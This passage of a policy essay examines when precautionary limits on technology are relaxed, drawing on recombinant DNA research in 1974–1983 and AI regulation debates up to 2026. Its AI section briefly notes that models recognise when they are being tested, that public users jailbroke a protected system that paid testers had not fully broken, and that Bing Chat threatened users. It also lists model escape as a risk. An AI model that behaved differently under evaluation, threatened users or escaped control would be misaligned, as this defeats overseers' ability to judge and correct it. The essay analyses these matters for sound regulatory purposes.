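These results depend on the assumption that people learn at the same speed no matter how much they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm is discovered only through use, and that more use makes discovery more likely. Faster adoption can then be right even for someone who expects the technology to do more harm than good, because a short period of use may show that it is safe.

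A two-period example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Each period, full use gains society $1 billion if the technology is safe and costs it $10 billion if the technology is dangerous. The expected loss is $100 million per period, so the technology should stay banned if society can't learn more about whether it is dangerous.

Under learning by waiting, everyone knows the truth by the second period. Under learning by use, the chance of discovering a danger in the first period equals that period's use as a share of full use, so half use has a 50% chance of revealing it. In the second period, society chooses the best level of use given what it has learned. If use is irreversible, society cannot reduce it below the first period's level. The table gives the average total gain over both periods, in millions of dollars.

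| How people learn | Can they reverse use? | No use at first | Half use at first | Full use at first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By waiting | Yes | **900** | 850 | 800 |
| By waiting | No | **900** | 350 | −200 |
| By use | Yes | 0 | 350 | **800** |
| By use | No | 0 | **100** | −200 |

If waiting is enough to reveal the danger, nobody should use the technology yet. If only use reveals the danger and people can stop, they should use the technology fully at once. Partial use is the best of the three choices when only use reveals the danger and use is hard to undo, because people would learn nothing by waiting, and full use would leave them stuck with a disaster one time in ten.

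Many real technologies fall between these cases. Gans notes that laboratory tests are weaker when a technology's effects depend on how people respond to it. A social media algorithm, for instance, may look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once millions use it. However, the example assumes that harm appears promptly. If it took longer than one period to appear, early use would expose people to the danger without revealing it in time.

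Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They assume that the technology is irreversible and that the company developing it knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to others. Under these assumptions, the policy with the best guaranteed result is a speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator does not need to know what the company knows. A company that stays below the cap has its own reason for caution, and in the model, that caution also benefits society. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later, which matters because companies often bet that a government will back down.

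Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how high the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. Their result supports moving in steps, but a reviewer must still set the size of each step based on the possible loss and the quality of the evidence.

### Legal tools

A legislature can build steps into a restriction in several ways, and each gives somebody a different job when the time comes for review.

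| Tool | Who carries the burden at the review date | How it goes wrong | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause (the limit lapses unless renewed) | Whoever wants to keep the limit | It lapses before the evidence is in, or politicians renew it out of habit | The expiry date is a year away and nobody has commissioned a study |
| Limit that stays until revoked | Whoever wants it gone, and there may be no review date | It outlives its reasons | The rule describes equipment that nobody uses any more |
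| Provisional measure with a review date | The regulator, who must update the evidence and justify keeping the limit | Each review finds the evidence insufficient and extends the limit | Two reviews in a row rely on the same studies |
| Conditional approval with monitoring | The company must show that it met the conditions, but the regulator often has to justify withdrawal | The company earns money from sales and neglects the monitoring | Studies are overdue or participants are dropping out |
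| Liability or insurance | There is no review date; after an injury, the victim usually has to prove the cause | The damage exceeds what the company can pay, or nobody can trace it | Insurers exclude the risk from their policies |

A sunset clause forces a decision but does not ensure that it is well informed. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. A national research programme then found no evidence that the crops were more dangerous to health or the environment than conventional ones, yet parliament has repeatedly extended the moratorium. Some supporters had other reasons, such as protecting the market for Swiss produce, and they were entitled to argue for them. But a clause that sets only an expiry date leaves open which findings should end the restriction.

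Provisional measures make somebody responsible for the missing research, as the WTO's food-safety agreement does. They suit cases where the possible harm is serious and the evidence can improve within a few years. But the regulator needs money for the research, or the power to make companies pay for it. Otherwise there will be no new evidence to review.

Conditional approval is closest to what the FAA did with twin-engine aircraft, and it worked there because airlines were already counting engine shutdowns. It is weaker when monitoring depends on people who have little reason to take part, such as patients who feel well.

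Liability lets companies proceed without permission and makes them pay for the harm they cause. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) sees advantages in tools that act after harm occurs, particularly liability. These tools work best when the harm can be traced to a company that can afford to pay for it. In the earlier example of a 0.1% yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm to society is $1 billion a year. But a company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay for the whole disaster.

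Legislators can combine these tools. For a grave and irreversible harm, they might keep the limit until the company meets stated conditions, and also require the regulator to pay for research and report on a fixed date. For a modest harm that people would notice quickly, a sunset clause backed by liability would usually be enough.

### Writing the conditions before the results are in

Whichever tool they use, regulators should write the conditions for relaxing a restriction before anyone sees the results. Once the results are known, supporters and opponents can each propose a threshold that produces the outcome they want. A target set in advance also gives companies something to work towards. Engine makers knew which shutdown rate they had to reach, and they improved their designs and maintenance until they reached it.

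The conditions should also set how often a company may apply. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 5% chance of passing any one review by luck. If its maker can apply every year with fresh data and needs to pass only once, the technology has about a 40% chance of passing within ten years. Reviewers can prevent this by judging all the data together, including data from failed applications.

Definitions need the same care as thresholds. When the FAA proposed its 2007 rule, Continental and United objected that its definition of a shutdown would count events in which the crew had not switched the engine off. Whether or not they were right, it was much better to settle the definition before an airline's approval depended on a particular event.

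Regulators should also decide in advance when they would restore the limit. The FAA kept monitoring engine shutdowns after it had approved a plane. Under the current regulation, which CustomsMobile reprints, the worldwide fleet of planes approved for 180-minute diversions must have no more than 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. For most planes approved for longer diversions, the maximum is 0.01.

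A trigger can go off by chance, especially for a small airline. In the FAA's example, a fleet of 100 planes that logs 730,000 engine-hours in a year could have seven shutdowns and still be below a limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of ten would exceed the limit after one shutdown and stay above it for a year. The FAA therefore does not revoke an airline's approval for a high rate alone. The airline must investigate and report what it is doing about the problem. If the FAA finds a common cause or a fault in the airline's whole programme, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw the approval.

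This graduated response suits a precursor such as an engine shutdown, which rarely hurts anyone. If the trigger is the disaster itself, or a precursor that leaves little time to act, the regulator should restore the limit first and then investigate.

A trigger is also of little use if the people it constrains can waive it, as NASA did with the launch restriction it imposed because of the O-rings. Someone outside the project should have to approve any waiver and publish the reasons.

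Conditions sometimes need to change, as they did when the FAA accepted tests of the 777 in place of years of service. The agency adopted the new requirements almost a year before it approved the plane, so Boeing still had to meet a standard it could have failed.

The conditions should cover missing reports as well as reports of harm. If a company stops reporting incidents, its record will look safer. A rule that suspends the permission when reports stop arriving gives the company a reason to keep looking for harm.

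## A worked case: recombinant DNA research, 1974 to 1983

American biologists restricted recombinant DNA research before it had harmed anyone, and nobody wrote down what evidence would end the restriction. Most of the restrictions were gone within nine years. The people who relaxed the rules could point to the absence of observed harm, but they also had several better arguments, and it is easy to overstate how much the absence of harm justified their decision.

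### From a pause to routine exemptions

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that this might give people cancer (Pollack and Cobb, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, 2022). He telephoned Berg, who put the experiment off.

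By 1973 biologists could easily cut and join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or other cells.

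About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to end the pause but keep safeguards. These were to match the estimated risk as closely as possible, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later in 1975.

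In June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded. They banned some experiments and assigned each of the others to one of four levels of physical containment (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*).

| Level | Main precautions |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
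| P3 | Air flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets |

The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, an idea from Asilomar. At the lowest, EK1, researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, they had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory. They also had to submit data on how well the weakened strain survived.

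Fredrickson soon thought the rules needed revising, but they included no procedure for changing them. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he describes them as "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The NIH's advisory committee began a revision in January 1977. After two rounds of public comment and two public hearings, the new rules took effect in January 1979. They lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous.

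They also let anyone propose a further change, which the committee would consider at an open meeting after at least 30 days' public notice. The NIH then amended the rules about every three months. By August 1982 it had exempted many more experiments and reduced the number that needed approval in advance. Some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary, but the NIH kept both the committee and the rules.

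### A burden without a standard

The 1974 letter put the burden of proof on scientists who wanted to do the experiments. They were to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter did not say how much better the evaluation had to be, or who would judge.

The burden was also hard to meet because the forbidden experiments were the ones most likely to show how dangerous the work was. At Asilomar, scientists lacked data, so they invented scenarios and argued about how to rank them. Fredrickson later joked that the NIH's committee had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". Voting was a reasonable way to choose temporary precautions, but it did not establish which result would justify removing them.

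### "No indication of harm"

By early 1978 Berg thought the original fears had been "exaggerated and unwarranted". He wrote in *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)* (National Library of Medicine) that scientists in the United States and abroad had carried out more than 250 investigations with "no indication of harm" to people or the environment.

The draft is undated, but Berg's correspondence places it at about February 1978. On 14 February Nathans (1978), who had signed the 1974 letter, wrote to Berg approving a "proposed letter" but querying two passages. One claimed a radical change in scientists' views of how genes work in disease, and the other mentioned public anxiety. Nathans also asked whether anyone had really isolated the gene for somatostatin, a hormone. The draft contains both passages and the somatostatin claim, and somebody has written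 "synthesis" by hand next to the word "isolation".

Berg wrote on behalf of the 1974 signatories, but it is unclear how many accepted the final wording. When Berg (1977) sent Nathans four earlier drafts, two other signatories had contributed ideas and another, Norton Zinder, wanted to wait. Three of those drafts included an admission that scientists needed more experiments on how well a wider variety of altered organisms survived, but the 1978 draft does not.

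The statement seems never to have been published. In July 1978 Hoechst UK (1978), a drug company, was still writing to ask Berg when it would appear. The statement was meant to stop Congress from passing a law, and Berg had told Nathans that it might be unnecessary if the bills failed. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Berg did express the same view in a letter to a senator in January 1979, writing that four years of data, discussion and experience had shown the early concerns to be "no longer warranted" (Berg, 1979).

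The 250 investigations were weak evidence for that view. By the rule of three, 250 investigations without a disaster put an upper bound of 1.2% on the chance of disaster per investigation. At that rate, another 10,000 investigations could cause 120 disasters. Suppose a reviewer initially saw a 10% chance that the technique was dangerous enough to start an epidemic once in 10,000 investigations. After 250 investigations without an epidemic, the reviewer should still have put that chance at 9.8%.

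The record is weaker still if no one was looking for harm, and Berg's draft mentions no study of laboratory workers' health. Doctors would probably have noticed a severe new epidemic, but they could easily have missed a few extra stomach upsets among laboratory staff. The oldest experiments were only about five years old, too recent to reveal a slow cancer. Scientists had deferred or banned the experiments they feared most, so the record contained little evidence about those.

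An older accident provided better evidence about cancer. In the late 1950s, SV40 contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, which several million people received. At a meeting in 1973, experts found no sign that cancer had become more common among these people or that the type of cancer had changed, though they thought a fuller study was necessary. This evidence covered far more people than any laboratory employs, with more than a decade of follow-up. It was reassuring about the virus itself, but it could not show what would happen if bacteria carrying the virus's genes settled in someone's gut.

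### Falmouth and the weakness of K-12

An accident with altered *E. coli* can become an epidemic only if the bacteria enter a person and either survive in the gut or pass the new gene to other bacteria that can. The gene then has to work in a way that causes illness, and bacteria carrying it have to spread to other people. Scientists could study each step without waiting for an epidemic.

In June 1977, infectious disease specialists and molecular biologists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss the E. coli strain K-12. The strain came from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s, and after half a century in laboratories it was badly suited to life in the gut. Volunteers who swallowed large numbers of the bacteria usually got rid of them within days. K-12 had not caused dysentery even when researchers gave it genes from a bacterium that does.

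Talbot, an NIH official, says the consensus is that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot make it cause disease. A bacterium needs many traits at once to cause an epidemic, including the ability to attach to the gut, resist the body's defences and reach new hosts. A typical experiment added less than one part in a thousand to its DNA. This reasoning applied to thousands of insertions that nobody had yet tried, which a count of past experiments does not cover.

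Some of this evidence had been available earlier. At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists had presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids, small loops of DNA, to other gut bacteria. One of them, Ephraim Anderson, asked members of a panel proposing strict rules to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. Fredrickson later wrote that the people who drafted the guidelines had especially lacked advice from experts on infection.

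The Falmouth meeting left two other dangers less settled. One was that K-12 might pass a new gene to hardier bacteria in the gut, which some participants said the meeting had not ruled out. Researchers could reduce this risk by using plasmids that do not readily move between bacteria, but that was an argument for keeping a safeguard.

The other danger was that bacteria might harm the person carrying them without causing an epidemic. A critique printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) warned of *E. coli* "churning out insulin in our guts". This was unlikely too, because K-12 could not settle in the gut, although a worker might swallow the bacteria repeatedly.

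A discovery in 1977 showed that accidents of this kind were less likely than had been thought. Biologists found that many genes of animals and plants contain stretches of DNA that the cell must cut out of its working copy before making a protein. Bacteria generally cannot do this, so a random piece of human DNA would seldom make them produce a working human protein. But researchers who wanted bacteria to make insulin soon got round this by building a gene without the extra stretches, so the discovery gave no reassurance about deliberate production. For such work, the 1978 rules required prior approval for certain experiments using more than 10 litres of culture, and companies submitted their plans voluntarily.

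### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, directly tested one of the main fears, that bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could release a working virus. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn hamsters. Their team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened K-12, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and later checked the mice for antibodies to polyoma. The test was sensitive because a tiny dose of the ordinary virus is enough to infect a mouse.

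Opponents of the research sued in May 1977 to stop the experiment, and a federal court refused to block it in March 1978. The team did the work in a P4 laboratory and published the main results in *Science* in early 1979.

- Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected no mice, whether the team fed or injected them.
- Purified plasmids containing the viral DNA did not infect mice either. When the team cut the viral DNA free of the plasmid and injected it, mice did become infected.
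- The team also put viral DNA into a virus that attacks bacteria. When this carried two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, injections of it could infect mice, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

The infections from the freed DNA made the negative results more convincing, because they showed that the team could detect an infection. Rowe and Martin concluded that putting the viral DNA into K-12 made it much less dangerous than the natural virus, which laboratories already handled.

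Critics, including the biologist Barbara Rosenberg, focused on the infections from the double copies. The infections showed that a virus could reach an animal by a new route, and the critics thought bacteria might carry it to places the virus could not reach alone. That was a fair objection to any claim that the risk was zero. But the route required an unusual arrangement of DNA and an injection, and it worked badly. The experiment was good evidence that cloning viral DNA in K-12 was safer than growing the virus, though it provided no evidence about toxins, hormones, or bacteria better able to live in the gut.

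*Science* published the results after the revised guidelines had taken effect, so the results also cannot explain the first relaxation. They were more useful in later rounds of changes.

### Gene exchange in nature

Berg's draft also argued that supposedly novel combinations of DNA could arise in nature. In 1977 Stanley Cohen and Shing Chang had shown that an enzyme biologists used to cut DNA could also help join pieces of DNA, including mouse DNA, inside living bacteria. If bacteria had been picking up animal genes for millions of years, the relevant exposure was far greater than that in 250 investigations.

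Cohen and Chang had treated their bacteria to make them take up DNA, so the experiment showed that such exchanges were possible, not how often they happened. A combination that occurs in nature can still be harmful. A rare harmful bacterium might die out in the wild before anyone noticed it, while a laboratory might grow billions of copies. The argument weakened the claim that biologists were making combinations that never occurred in nature, but it could not show that any particular experiment was safe.

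### What the critics disputed

Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, had relied on that barrier. He feared that moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms could affect evolution in ways nobody could predict or undo. Evidence of natural exchange weakened this fear without disproving it. But the fear came with no prediction that could be tested within a few years, so a reviewer who let it decide the matter would have had to keep the restriction indefinitely.

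Other critics questioned who was making the decisions. Berg had chosen the participants at Asilomar, most of them molecular biologists. The NIH both funded and oversaw the research, and its advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists. Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that scientists had defined the problem as one of laboratory containment and so pushed aside wider questions about how people might use the technology.

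In her history *Molecular Politics*, Susan Wright argues that the prospect of legislation influenced the meetings at which scientists assessed the risks, including Falmouth. In her account, participants concentrated on epidemics, the fear they could most easily dispel, and the public then heard their narrow conclusion as a general assurance of safety. The criticism is partly right, because some scientists moved too quickly from "K-12 will not cause an epidemic" to the much broader claim that "recombinant DNA research is safe".

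However, leaving out outsiders did not always favour the researchers. The infection experts whom the molecular biologists left out at the start would probably have argued for looser rules on K-12. People with no career in the field also reached a conclusion similar to the NIH's. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and appointed a board of residents to study it. The board included a nurse, an engineer, the owner of a heating-oil business and Krimsky. According to Talbot, none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

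The 1978 revision enlarged the NIH's committee to 25 members and reserved at least six places for people who knew about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. This broader committee kept relaxing the rules, which makes it harder to attribute the relaxation to the researchers' self-interest alone.

Enforcement was another weak point. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quotes a Harvard critic who pointed out that every level of containment required insect control, yet the critic's own building was full of ants that nobody could get rid of. A clean record in such buildings is little evidence of how well containment works. But the NIH could punish scientists through their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients without permission, and the NIH penalised Cline's current grants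 and made new ones harder to get for three years.

*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the December 1978 guidelines also suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who advocated special precautions. For experiments in *E. coli* K-12, researchers had explained specifically why the feared epidemic was very unlikely, so it was fair to ask anyone who still wanted strict containment to describe how the harm would occur.

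For other bacteria, or for genes that make powerful toxins, nobody had yet produced such an explanation. In those cases the NIH mostly kept the burden on researchers, in practice if not in principle. It required separate approval for new host organisms and still banned some of the most worrying experiments, though it could grant exceptions. Researchers complained that waiting for a decision on a new host, such as yeast, amounted to a ban. The delays were frustrating, but evidence that K-12 was feeble did not show that a hardier organism would be safe.

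### Why the relaxation was justified, and what the delay cost

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, researchers' experience showed within a few years that the dangers were minimal. But the years without an accident contributed little evidence. The best reason to relax the rules in 1978 was the evidence about K-12, which showed that the path to an epidemic was blocked at several points. The case would have been almost as strong with only 25 investigations, but much weaker with 2,500 investigations and no knowledge of how K-12 behaves in the gut.

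Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Fredrickson noted in 1991 that none of the dangers debated at Asilomar had appeared, but argued against judging the conference by that outcome, because the participants could not have known it. The same applies to the 1978 revision, which should be judged by the evidence available at the time.

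The restrictions hampered research. Berg complained to the senator that experiments had to wait months for review and that American scientists were moving abroad to escape the rules. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimated in 2000 that the restrictions had delayed the research by two or three years at most. Walters had served three terms on the NIH's committee and admired its work, so he may have underestimated the delay, but bacteria were already producing human insulin by the end of the 1970s.

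Walters thought the initial caution prudent, given what scientists knew in 1975, and put more blame on the lack of a procedure for revising the rules. The NIH could also have started its safety research sooner. It published its first plan for a programme to assess the risks in April 1979, after relaxing the guidelines. If it had brought in infection specialists and paid for tests like Rowe and Martin's from the start, it might have relaxed the rules for K-12 a year or two earlier and had better evidence about the remaining hazards.

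People often cite recombinant DNA because it ended well, so the case is a poor guide to how often fears based on conjecture turn out to be exaggerated. The fear that donated blood could spread variant CJD was also conjecture when American regulators acted on it, and it was correct. Unlike many reviewers, the recombinant DNA biologists could also do most of their work in an organism that scientists had studied for decades, and they could make it weaker.

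## Applying the tests to AI models

The biologists who relaxed the recombinant DNA rules could explain why a weakened laboratory bacterium was unlikely to start an epidemic. Nobody can yet give as good a reason to think the strongest AI models are safe, and developers replace those models every few months. Much of the evidence about their safety is therefore inconclusive, but at the end of 2026 an American developer can usually release a model anyway.

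### Who carries the burden now

California came closest to changing this in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have assessed that risk themselves, subject to outside audits, and the state's attorney general would have had to prove any breach in court. A developer whose assessment was inconclusive could have released the model at the risk of a lawsuit.

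Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Casper and colleagues quote Newsom's demand for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science" and a letter from members of Congress who objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but his veto kept the existing default, under which an unproven danger does not delay a release.

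A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, but no official has to approve a model. Like companies that register a chemical in the EU, developers carry a burden of production but not a burden of persuasion. If the evidence is inconclusive, they can release the model as long as they publish what the law requires. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but by September 2026 had pushed to toughen it.

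That month OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and "alignment-evaluation gates", which are pre-release tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Such gates would put the burden of proof on developers. Whether an inconclusive test would block a release would depend on how Congress wrote the rule, and this matters a great deal because models often recognise when they are being tested.

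Three weeks later, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to fix any problems these checks find. If a check is inconclusive, the company decides what to do.

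Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, puts the burden of proof on the government. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), officials could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. If the evidence was inconclusive, the department would lose and the model would stay available.

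Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Much would also depend on how a judge interpreted "foreseeable and imminent". If it meant that the harm must be more likely than not to happen soon, a 40% chance of a thousand deaths would not be enough to block the model.

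Anthropic had some reason to want judges involved. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* covers a case in which a federal judge found that the Defense Department had labelled the company a security risk in retaliation for its public criticism. But a law could guard against such retaliation without making officials prove their case first. It could let them block a model for a few weeks and require them to justify the order in court within that time.

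Anthropic promised to revise the draft's limits on state AI laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later asked for more than the draft contained. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation on risk assessment, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment.

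A wait gives evaluators time to find problems, but it does not require anyone to show that there are none. If the evidence is still inconclusive when the wait ends, the company can go ahead unless someone with the power to stop it does so. American drug law worked this way between 1938 and 1962, when an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act in time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, and even waiting 90 days for each would add only about a year and a half.

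The disagreement about pace is partly about the burden of proof. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise, so it continues under uncertainty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei responds to calls for a pause by arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a serious drawback of a precautionary regime in one country, but it is also a reason to seek an international agreement, as Lifland does.

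### What a developer's proof would look like

If the burden moved to developers, they would probably try to meet it with a safety case. In a safety case, the developer states a claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not enable a major cyberattack", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer looks for gaps, and a significant gap blocks the release.

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer might use:

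- **Inability.** The model cannot do the harm, even with its safeguards off. The evidence is that skilled testers tried to make it succeed and failed.
- **Control.** The model might be able to do the harm, but restrictions and monitoring would stop it. To check this, testers make a model attack the safeguards.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could do the harm but would not. This is the hardest to support while models can recognise tests.
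- **Deference.** AI advisers that people already have good reason to trust judge the model safe. This only moves the problem to the advisers.

Small doubts about the claims in a safety case add up. If the case rests on three independent claims that must all be true, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 86% sure of the whole case. To be 99% sure of the whole case, the reviewer would need to be 99.7% sure of each claim.

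A promising test result can fail to carry over to wider use. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test in which developers paid people to try to get harmful answers out of a protected system. In 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test questions, though many succeeded on some. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one complete success per 1,000 hours. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten questions within five days. A popular model faces far more hours of attack than any paid test can provide.

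A written safety case can also be an empty exercise. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the actual one assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and they relied on that record instead of the analysis that was supposed to test it. An AI developer who has released a dozen models without disaster could easily make the same mistake, so somebody who does not gain from the release should judge the safety case.

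Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that they would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

### How much evidence a rule should need

Newsom's veto belongs to a wider dispute over how much evidence should come before regulation. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and a blueprint of which policies would suit which future conditions. If governments adopted such a blueprint in advance, they could use it to decide when to loosen a rule as well as when to impose one.

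Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a policy that waits for evidence will neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but it may still describe them in subtly worse terms.

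They add that technology companies pay for much AI research, and that five of the 17 authors who called for a high standard had business ties that the article did not list. Readers should have known about those ties, although the ties don't make the argument wrong. Researchers who study catastrophes may also be biased, because their careers may depend on finding them.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they must work, such as duties to keep records or report incidents. They list 15 goals for rules that would produce more evidence, and find that six countries and the EU could all adopt substantially more of them. Bommasani and colleagues also support incident reporting and monitoring, but don't say exactly what regulators should do about them. The two sides therefore disagree less about a reporting law like SB 53 than about a bill like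 SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market.

Even there, a single high standard for all committal rules is hard to defend. The evidence a limit needs depends on the size of the harm and how easily people could undo the limit or repair the damage. A six-week delay can be justified on much weaker evidence than a permanent ban.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or unnecessary rules, but waiting may leave them unprepared for serious harm. The dilemma is harder to resolve for AI than for breast implants because AI models change while the evidence is coming in.

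In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to be transformative but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A resilient society can absorb a harm and recover from it, for example because it keeps good backups and repairs software flaws quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. Resilience is useful even if nobody can estimate that chance.

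Resilience also changes the calculation for lifting a limit, where the acceptable risk is the benefit divided by the harm. Suppose lifting a limit is worth $500 million a year and the feared cyberattack would cost $50 billion, so the acceptable risk is 1% a year. If better backups cut the cost of the attack to $10 billion, the acceptable risk rises to 5%. But resilience can do little about a harm that nobody would survive, so the case for limits on AI systems that might escape human control has to be judged separately.

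### Three limits that companies relaxed

Companies have already loosened several limits they had set on their own AI models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

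When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That record covered nine months of use of the smaller versions, and people could easily have missed misuse because machine-written text is hard to recognize. OpenAI had better evidence from a survey by Cornell University researchers, in which people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. Releasing the full model therefore added little danger. Waiting also had less benefit because two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

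Releasing GPT-2 was reasonable, though OpenAI could not have reversed the release once people had downloaded the model. The release is weak evidence about later ones, because GPT-2 could not do most of what people now fear from AI.

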